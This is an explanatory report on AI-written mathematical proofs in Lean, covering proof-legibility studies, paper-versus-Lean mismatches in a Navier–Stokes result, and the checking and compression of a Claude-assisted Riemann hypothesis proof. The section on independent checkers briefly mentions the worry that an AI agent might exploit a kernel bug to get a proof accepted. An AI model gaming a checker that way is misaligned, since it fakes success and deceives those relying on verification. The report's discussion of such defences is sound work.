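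*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so readers of the other proofs have no record of how the model found them.

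### Why lemmas make proofs shorter

Suppose a proof has 20 layers, and each layer adds one step that uses the result of the layer below twice. If every result has a name, each layer takes one part and the whole proof has 20. If no result has a name, each layer has to contain two full copies of the layer below:

parts in layer n = 1 + 2 × (parts in layer n − 1) = 2^n − 1.

The second layer then has 3 parts, the third has 7 and the twentieth has 1,048,575. Both versions prove the same theorem, but a person could read only the one with lemmas.

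Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that compressibility sets human mathematics apart from the mass of all valid deductions, because people discover and value mathematics that they can compress with nested definitions, lemmas and theorems. They tested the idea on Mathlib, Lean's main library, which hundreds of people have written and reviewed. They report that entries stay about equally long however many layers lie beneath them, while their fully expanded length grows exponentially.

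Naming a result also takes space, so it doesn't always pay. If a claim has a proof of p steps and the argument uses it u times, naming it shortens the argument when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

If a claim has a ten-step proof and is needed three times, proving it once as a separate result removes 20 steps and adds 4. Separating out a claim that is needed only once always makes the proof longer, because it adds 2 steps and removes none.

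### Measuring OpenAI's proofs

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, used this rule to compare OpenAI's proofs with human ones. He compiled a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library, about as many as his laptop could handle. The sample contains about 36,000 theorems. He compared it mainly with Mathlib, but Mathlib's contributors polish their proofs for others to reuse, so he also included some research code that people had written to prove particular results.

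He measured the complete derivation that Lean builds from what an author types. The derivation and the typed text can differ greatly in size because authors often call automated tactics, which are commands that find part of the proof. One word in the text can add many steps to the derivation.

For each proof, Aryal calculated how long it would be with no intermediate claims at all. He then calculated how much shorter it would get if every repeated piece that was worth naming had a name, and how much of that shortening the author's own claims achieved:

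share achieved = log₂(full size ÷ size with the author's useful claims) ÷ log₂(full size ÷ size with all useful names).

For instance, if a proof has 1,000 steps in full, 800 with the author's claims and 500 with all useful names, the share is 0.32 ÷ 1, or 32%. For a whole library, he summed the numerators and denominators separately over all proofs of at least ten steps.

| | Mathlib | Human research code | OpenAI |
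|---|---|---|---|
| Share of available shortening achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, in proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
| Proofs that their intermediate claims make larger | 13% | 26% | 40% |

OpenAI's proofs use much less of the available shortening than Mathlib's do, even without automation. But most proofs could be shortened only slightly. Aryal's averages imply that a typical OpenAI proof is about 10% longer than it needs to be, compared with about 2% for Mathlib. Repetition within individual proofs is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people find AI-written mathematics hard to read.

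The true room for improvement may be larger, because Aryal counted only identical repeats. Mathematicians usually write more general lemmas. They might prove a statement for every whole number, then use it for 3 in one place and 7 in another. If an AI model proves the two cases separately, the passages differ, so Aryal's count leaves them out even though one lemma could have replaced both.

Most of the difference in the last row of the table arises because OpenAI's proofs contain intermediate claims far more often. Among proofs that have any, the claims make the proof about 85% larger in OpenAI's library and about 76% larger in Mathlib. A larger proof isn't necessarily harder to read. Stating that a ≤ c, because a ≤ b and b ≤ c, makes a proof longer but lets the reader see where the argument has got to. Mathlib's authors use 74% of their intermediate claims only once, so they evidently think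 a claim can be worth stating even for a single use. Claims that the proof never uses are waste, but they make up only 2% of OpenAI's claims and 1% of Mathlib's.

### First impressions that didn't hold up

OpenAI's proofs have a median of 27 steps per theorem, compared with 18.5 for Mathlib's. Aryal traced most of the extra length to automation rather than a wordier style. OpenAI's proofs call automated tactics 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Mathlib's. These tactics generated 32% of all steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9% in Mathlib's.

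"Most" may be too strong. If we pick one OpenAI project and one from Mathlib at random, the OpenAI project has longer proofs 87% of the time, or 73% if we count only proofs that call no automation. The human research code had 29 steps per theorem, the same as OpenAI's, so some of the remaining gap may come from what the proofs are for.

Aryal also dropped other early findings. It had seemed that OpenAI's proofs could be shortened slightly more than Mathlib's by using their own claims, but the difference disappeared in proofs without automation. After 67 projects, OpenAI also seemed to save more than Mathlib by reusing lemmas within a project, but after 94 the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

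He also trained a simple language model on Mathlib's text, and it predicted OpenAI's text much less well. But 76% of that gap came from the names of lemmas, assumptions and definitions, so the test mostly measured naming habits.

One difference that remained is in the kinds of steps the proofs use. Aryal first measured how much random samples of Mathlib differ from the rest of the library. The mix of steps in OpenAI's library differs from Mathlib's by 5.8 times that amount, or 3.4 to 3.9 times after allowing for automation. This comparison doesn't control for subject, so part of the difference may come from the topics the model worked on.

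These corrections make the surviving results more believable, especially since Anthropic's Claude Code wrote all the analysis software. Aryal checked the software against theorems that its measurements had to satisfy. One check initially failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to. A theorem can't fail, so he examined an apparent counterexample and found two errors in the software.

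### Four other AI-written libraries

Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compared four other AI-written libraries, none of them OpenAI's, with Mathlib and two smaller human-written ones. They measured the text that authors write instead of the derivation that Lean builds from it. (Tokens here are the words and symbols of Lean code.)

| | Human-written libraries | AI-written libraries |
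|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21 to 0.64 | 0.81 to 3.22 |
| Length of the median proof, in tokens | 10 to 17 | 22 to 49 |
| Results that no other file can use | 1% to 4% | 14% to 37% |

Both studies find that AI models state many more intermediate facts inside their proofs than people do, and both suggest that authorship is only part of the reason. The human-written research code in Aryal's study fell between Mathlib and OpenAI's library on this measure. Asher and Pellegrino found 0.89 claims per theorem in the separate archive where Mathlib's volunteers keep one-off proofs, about as many as in two of the AI-written libraries. People apparently also write this way when they want to reach one result and move on. But they rarely closed off their results from other files, even in the archive (3.3%).

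The studies differ on why AI-written proofs are long. The AI-written proofs that Asher and Pellegrino measured are longer in the words a reader would see. Aryal's explanation, automation, can't account for this, because a call to an automated tactic takes only a few tokens and usually replaces a longer passage. Both explanations could be right, since the libraries are different.

The two studies also differ on claims that are used only once. In Aryal's measure, such a claim counts against the proof, which would be smaller without it. Asher and Pellegrino see it as a possible lemma that other proofs could use if the author moved it out and named it. Their view seems more useful to someone trying to learn the mathematics, because a fact needed once in this proof may be needed again in another.

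However, moving claims out of a proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will reuse them. In two of the AI-written libraries, at least half the text belongs to results that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib. Many of these results form chains of lemmas, each used only to prove the next. Such a chain splits a long proof into many short ones, with few ideas that a reader could learn once and recognize later.

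Neither study had people read the proofs, so the figures describe features that probably affect legibility without measuring it.

### Shortening proofs automatically

If length is the problem, models can already shorten proofs with little computation. *Par for the Proof* (Rao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to rewrite 60 Lean proofs so that they were shorter, quicker to check and still valid in other versions of Lean. An OpenAI model proposed a rewritten proof, Lean measured it, and the system kept it only if it beat the best score so far. Measuring a typical attempt took about six seconds.

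The 60 proofs shrank from 85,453 tokens to 11,356, at an average cost of $2.83 each. Lean checked every version, so the shorter proofs are still correct. Spending the same on each of the 36,000 theorems in Aryal's sample would total about $100,000.

But the competition rewarded proofs for being short rather than readable. One way to shorten a proof is to replace its last steps with a single automated command such as "grind", which searches for the missing argument. The ten proofs of university competition problems shrank from a total of 27,324 tokens to 874, or about 87 each. Someone reading a proof made up mostly of such commands can tell that the theorem holds but learns little about why.

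Replacing steps with a command and using a good lemma both shorten a proof, but the command hides the steps, whereas the lemma gives the reader an idea she can use again. A system meant to help readers would need a different score, such as one that rewards proofs for using general lemmas that also shorten other proofs in the library.

### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Most mathematicians will read OpenAI's papers, not the Lean code. Cook noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) that OpenAI posted the paper and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof at the same time. OpenAI's repository describes the Lean code as formalizing the results in the paper, so readers might assume that Lean has checked the paper's argument.

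Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that this doesn't follow. They begin with a simple claim, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That can't be right, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean. Astra instead found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think that the original argument was sound.

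This happens because a model that formalizes a proof revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing in this process compares the code's reasoning with the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to succeed. Kim and Lee's translator was similarly free to depart from the solver's reasoning.

Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes a derivative in a fixed direction and F is a known function that repeats in two directions. Both versions limit how large the solution φ and its first m derivatives can be, using derivatives of F:

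paper: size of φ up to m derivatives ≤ C × size of F up to m + 4 derivatives

Lean: size of φ up to m derivatives ≤ K × size of F up to m + 5 derivatives.

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The paper makes the stronger claim, because it needs to know less about F.

This mismatch looks harmless. We can write F as a sum of waves. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the amplitude of the wave with frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^(m+4). Solving for φ can multiply each amplitude by about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by another k^m, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so together they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k². The sum of these contributions over all k is finite, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof needs a fifth because it uses a cruder estimate with 1/k⁴.

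The other mismatch is more fundamental and occurs in an argument that two solutions of the equations must be identical. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean version's bound also uses the derivative of that difference, which measures how steeply it changes from place to place, and the paper's bound doesn't follow directly from the Lean one. The paper relies on a theorem from an earlier work, while the Lean code instead uses an easier fact and an inequality that introduces the derivative.

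Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's lemmas, which need the same peer review as any others. A mathematician who wants to use the bound with four derivatives in her own work has to rely on the written argument or check it herself, because Lean has checked only the weaker version.

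The paper can still explain why the theorem holds. In the terms used here, it may be a good justification of the result, but it isn't a faithful account of what Lean checked. The same mismatch can arise in human work, because a person who formalizes a proof may change an estimate or find an easier route.

Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't settle the matter, because someone would then have to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical language can be harder than the halting problem. No program can solve that problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. But such results concern the hardest possible cases. When the researchers asked Astra about the two passages in the Navier–Stokes paper, it described each mismatch in just over three minutes. They had told it where to look and checked its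 answers by hand, but a publisher could run similar comparisons for every lemma in a paper.

### Checking the statement

A mismatch in the statement of a theorem would be more serious, since Lean would then have proved something else. But people have much less to read if they check only the statements. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured OpenAI's August release and found that the statements made up 0.263% of the Lean code. The statement of one major October result, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines.

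Someone still has to read the statements. According to Kallel and El Louadi, OpenAI's records show that no human expert in the field had checked the August statements. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

Mathematicians can become confident that a result is true before they understand its proof. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a way of describing each small region with complex numbers so that the descriptions fit together smoothly. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. Alpöge wrote the nearly 100-page paper with Claude, and Kakaes reports that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then proved a version of the statement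 formally, which made geometers more confident that it was true. Another mathematician, Phillip Engel, wrote a note that streamlined and clarified Alpöge's arguments, and did enough of the calculations to convince himself. But in September Abouzaid said that the work of digesting the proof and relating it to the formal one had only just begun.

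## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts out as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum is finite only when s is large enough, but mathematicians extend the function to other values, including complex numbers. These have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the "real part". The zeta function equals zero at every negative even number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this conjecture, if true, gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, a standard formula predicts 50,849,235 primes below a billion, which is 1,701 more than the actual count of 50,847,534. If the hypothesis is true, such differences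 never grow much faster than the square root of the number, which for a billion is about 31,600.

### A proof without a paper

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no paper. The code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and only one file contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026).

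Alpöge wrote in his note that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he explained that the number was a joke and that he finds large numbers extremely funny. He apologized for the confusion and admitted that the code was full of junk, though it compiled (Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) summarizes his message). He had expected mathematicians to see the humour, as 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) reports, but many people took the number seriously.

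Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, steering it repeatedly, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Even so, he said that Claude had outpaced him near the end and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved. So probably nobody could have explained the whole argument on the day of the announcement.

### The four checks

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Volunteers answered all four within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the results:

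1. Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement and used nothing but Mathlib.
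4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own checker and several others accepted it.

The third check confirms that the theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" states the Riemann hypothesis. An author could redefine the zeta function as something much simpler somewhere in the 175,187 files, and a theorem with that name would then be easy to prove. The check rules this out by comparing the theorem with a file that uses only Mathlib's definitions.

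The fourth check depends on the kernel, the small program at the centre of Lean that must accept every step. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so people also run independently written checkers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that these extra checks became more urgent in 2026, when AI models got very good at finding such bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes only that ordinary set theory is sound, as most of mathematics does.

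Checking the proof took very little time. Sutherland's first-day log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that con-leche checked the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it adds no unproved assumptions.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. That seems justified, because an undetected error would have to get past several independent programs run on many different machines, including one program that has been proved correct. The checks establish that the theorem is true but don't show why.

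### Why someone still has to read the statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but a person has to decide whether the stated theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through everything that a person has to read, which is about twenty lines. The central one can be put in words as follows:

whenever ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s other than 1 and the negative even numbers, s has real part 1/2.

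The formal statement includes the condition that s is not 1 because every function in Lean has a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one, about −0.977. The statement comes from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The version Loeffler first announced did not have this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

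A mistake like that would at least have come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone restricted the statement to zeros with a real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that no such zeros exist, so Lean would accept a short proof, and we would learn nothing new from the theorem. A reader of a proved statement should therefore look mainly for conditions that exclude too much.

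This matters more for the generalized hypothesis. Many people have read Mathlib's statement about the zeta function, but three statements about L-functions are new in Alpöge's release. They cover only zeros with a real part strictly between 0 and 1, or greater than 1/2. These conditions exclude only what they should. Artificial Wasteland shows that some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, which mathematicians also leave out of the hypothesis.

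### How the argument goes

People immediately started trying to explain the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides it into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps.

The first step sets a ceiling. Take a running total over the primes and their powers up to x, and subtract its expected value. The proof combines several totals of this kind into one, G(x), that satisfies

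G(x) ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for every x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2). There are such windows with Y as large as we like, and ε can be any small positive number.

The second step rules out zeros with a real part above 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave to G(x) that grows roughly like x^0.6, and the totals are combined so that this wave can't cancel out. With ε = 0.01, the ceiling is x^0.59. The wave eventually outgrows this ceiling, and the proof shows that G(x) would have to exceed it in one of the windows, so there is no such zero. For a zero closer to 1/2, the same argument works with a smaller ε.

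The last step uses a symmetry. Apart from the negative even numbers, zeros of the zeta function come in mirror pairs around the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second step ruled out. All these zeros must therefore lie on the line.

A mathematics student could follow most of this, and Lean has checked the second and third steps separately, taking the ceiling as an assumption. The first step is harder. It uses a chain of about √x "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another, so x = 1,000,000 requires about a thousand lifts. It also draws on several other advanced theories. Torres, citing Quanta's coverage, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So a reader would have trouble with the concepts as well as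 the length.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein links to a guide that he wrote with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright.

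If the guide's thirteen hypotheses match what Lean has checked, a reader can take them on trust and follow the rest. But someone has to compare the two, because a written argument can differ from its Lean version, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Like the atlas, the guide is clearest about the parts that were already easiest to understand. Rubinstein calls it a working draft and lists what remains to be written up.

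### Trimming that failed

Other volunteers tried to shrink the code itself. A project called rh-trim looked for theorems and definitions that the final result never uses. Deleting them would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Jay also reports that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including established theories that Mathlib lacked.

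*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, supports this picture. Its import data shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other, contrary to an online claim that 204 files were not referenced anywhere. A file can import another without using anything in it, so this doesn't by itself show that all the code was needed. The map also uses an automatic classifier to label each file with a field of mathematics. These labels match the ones a language model gives after reading the files only about half the time, which gives some idea of how hard it is to get even a rough overview.

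The proof could use nearly all of its 17 million lines without needing that many. Suppose one file proves that a certain sum equals an integral, and a distant file turns the integral back into the sum. A tool that deletes unused code would keep both steps because the final theorem depends on them, but someone who saw them next to each other would delete both.

### The rewriting of 25 November

Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, took roughly this approach. On 25 November he released a new version made with colleagues and Claude. He said he could not reveal much about the method, but that replacing definitions with their full contents had worked well. This gave him a long, flat proof in which he could find simplifications across files. He then grouped the result into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments, including one that removed everything connected with Vandiver's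 conjecture, another question in number theory.

There are two editions, a compact one with about 76,000 lines of code and a readable one with about 300,000. The readable edition has a clearer structure, much more documentation and a navigation guide. Claude wrote all the code and documentation.

Suppose a specialist can read and understand 100 lines an hour and works 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year.

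| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 170,000 hours, or 85 working years |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 760 hours, or 19 weeks |

The assumed reading speed of 100 lines an hour is a guess. For comparison, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a team needed about 20 work-years to write the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. That comes to about 12 lines an hour. Reading is faster than writing, but this mathematics is hard, so the assumed speed may be optimistic.

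Lines in the compact edition are probably also denser. The original took about 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, and the compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary one. This large drop in total computing work suggests that Sernau and Claude did more than hide steps behind automated commands. But the compile time per line has risen more than tenfold, and the slower machine may not explain all of that. The readable edition saves readers time only if they can read its lines nearly four times as fast as those in the compact edition. They may well be able to, and a reader who wants to learn the mathematics would probably prefer the readable edition even if it saved no time.

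Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to a paper of under 1,300 pages. This figure comes from scaling down a 250,000-page estimate that Alpöge had already said was a joke, so it has no real basis.

The rewriting did not make the proof less certain. Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition, and all six kernels they ran accepted it as a proof of the same five theorems. Sutherland checked both editions. Anthropic has not said how much computing the project used, but an outsider's attempt suggests that such work need not be expensive. A programmer called jychang wrote that he had finished about 70% of his own shortened proof, in 35,000 lines, with one AI agent on a $100 ChatGPT subscription. The remaining 30% may have been the hardest part.

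The cut from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 shortened the proof by a factor of about 230. Earlier in the year, people pruned an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions by much less, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Alpöge had bet that most of his proof was unnecessary, and it took five days to show that he was right. This is the best evidence so far for Letovsky's suggestion that an obscure AI proof may have an equivalent that is much easier to understand.

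The new version explains the theorem but not the original proof. Where Sernau and Claude replaced an argument, readers can't learn from the new version what the original argument did. Neither version records how Claude first found the argument, which would matter to someone studying how Claude reasons but hardly at all to a number theorist.

Nobody seems to have read all of either edition. When Sernau released them, he stressed that no mathematician had read the proof through and that it had no accompanying paper. By early December, no one had publicly reported a complete reading. At the speed assumed above, even someone who started the compact edition the day after its release would not finish until early April 2027.

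A group of 76 specialists could split the work, a thousand lines each, and finish in a week or two. They would probably find the needlessly complicated passages, but each would know only one small piece. Somebody would still have to learn how the pieces fit together, which is most of what mathematicians mean by understanding a proof.

### Does an unread proof count?

Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what Alpöge and Claude had achieved by 21 November, when people had checked the proof but could not read it.

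De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had already distinguished two notions of proof in September, in *After Math*, which discusses OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. A logical proof is a valid chain of deductions that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, pass on and use to make further progress. In their view a genuine proof is both. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first having some of the key ideas. AI models can now produce such a proof without any person having those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that OpenAI had provided an answer but not yet a solution.

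They also acknowledge that an intelligible but logically incomplete argument can hold mathematics back. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that one of Thurston's great theorems had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration" because he had published the insight without complete proofs.

In their later essay on the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof is special because it gives us a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, we can check it ourselves. This explains well why mathematicians value proofs, but it counts in favour of the Lean proof as much as against it. Anyone with a big enough computer can download Alpöge's proof and run con-leche on it in a few minutes. They then rely on a program and its makers, but not on Alpöge or Anthropic. Most number theorists who cite a long paper in a neighbouring field rely much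 more on other people's word.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI and claimed to prove the same generalized hypothesis. Brian Conrad, a specialist, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, as Torres reports, readers had written to Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. It is unclear whether anyone can repair the problems. Evidently, a proof can be readable and still contain problems that a specialist hasn't found after months of reading.

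The Lean and Mathlib communities took the other side, at least in practice. They congratulated Alpöge on a proof, without putting the word in quotation marks, and looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Aaronson expected the result to stand, because a Lean certificate is the strongest check there is, and thought that distilling the ideas would take years. Hales, who led the work on the Kepler conjecture, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and "unparalleled reliability". By that standard, the Riemann proof is better than most published proofs.

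Nesterov weakens the appeal to formal definitions a little. He calls it a "convenient lie" that mathematicians follow Hilbert's definition of proof, since to his knowledge none has ever submitted a paper that did. Their papers are arguments meant to convince other mathematicians that a proof meeting Hilbert's definition exists. Both camps can therefore claim the tradition, since Lean proofs meet the official definition and readable papers are what mathematicians have always written.

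Much of this dispute is about a word. Both sides agree that the theorem is true and that people don't yet understand why. In this report's terms, the proof is checkable but was at first illegible to everyone. The disagreement matters mainly for prizes, credit and careers. If a checked result counts as solving the problem, whoever explains it afterwards may get little recognition. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) argues that mathematics already has this bias, and rewards people for proving theorems when the real work is often finding the right definitions. Bessis writes that his own best results became easy once he had two good definitions. If he is right, the most valuable part of the Riemann proof may be a few definitions somewhere in the code, and the people who find them will deserve much of the credit.

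A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof, though. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but the test was guaranteed to be right only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Now it is guaranteed, and nobody had to follow Claude's argument to get that guarantee. (Since 2002 mathematicians have had another fast test that doesn't need the assumption.) Many other results that assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis are also now unconditional, as long as they need it only for Dirichlet L-functions. But people can't reuse the ideas in the proof until somebody works out what they are.

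Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Alpöge and his collaborators announced all three at about the same time. The most digested, a proof that an idealized fluid without friction can develop a singularity, has both a readable paper and a Lean version. Next is a similar result for fluids with friction. Its paper is "technically human-readable" and its strategy is broadly clear, but it still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, comes last. Tao expects it to take some time to digest, but notes that there is at least a human author to ask.

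It seems most sensible to rate a proof on a scale of how well people have digested it, because digestion can continue after the proof is complete. Within a week of Tao's post, the Riemann proof had a 265-page partial guide, an atlas and a documented edition. These moved it some way up the scale but did not change whether it was correct.

### The four-colour theorem and surveyability

Philosophers had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 map configurations and having a computer check them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He wrote that traditional proofs are convincing, formalizable and surveyable (a mathematician can go through them from start to finish). Nobody could do this for the four-colour proof, so believing it meant relying on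 a kind of experimental evidence that the computer had worked properly.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about mathematicians on Mars. One of them, Simon, is a genius who proves many theorems. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko asked how relying on a computer differs from relying on Simon. He answered that we have evidence that computers are reliable, but he thought this confirmed that the evidence was empirical.

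Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability isn't part of what makes something a proof. People survey a proof to check that it is one, and a computer gives them another way to check. In the same year Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on empirical assumptions, such as that whoever did a long calculation had done it correctly. Both replies seem right about correctness, but they don't remove the disappointment of people who had hoped to learn why four colours are enough.

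Later work largely settled the question of trust. In the 1990s another team reduced the number of configurations to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a general-purpose checker could verify, so nobody had to trust Appel and Haken's own programs anymore. The Riemann proof was verified this way from its first day, by more and better checkers. Tymoczko's worry about faulty computers therefore has less force now than it did in 1979.

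His story about Simon is more relevant. Appel and Haken devised the plan of their proof, and they knew what the computer was doing with each configuration and why that would settle the matter, even though its part was too long for people to work through. Claude supplied much of the Riemann argument, including steps that its human partner had not mastered. That makes Claude much more like Simon than Appel and Haken's computer was, except that a program can check Claude's proofs, and the Martians had no such program for Simon's.

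There is also more to gain from reading the Riemann proof than the four-colour proof. Someone who worked through all 633 configurations in the four-colour proof would mostly see the same kind of calculation repeated. The ceiling in the Riemann proof apparently depends on new ideas, and number theorists such as Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano are already discussing what those ideas might lead to. Tymoczko treated the four-colour proof as impossible for people to survey. The time needed to read the Riemann proof fell from 85 years to 19 weeks in five days, so whether a person can survey it may soon depend mostly on whether anyone is willing to spend the time.
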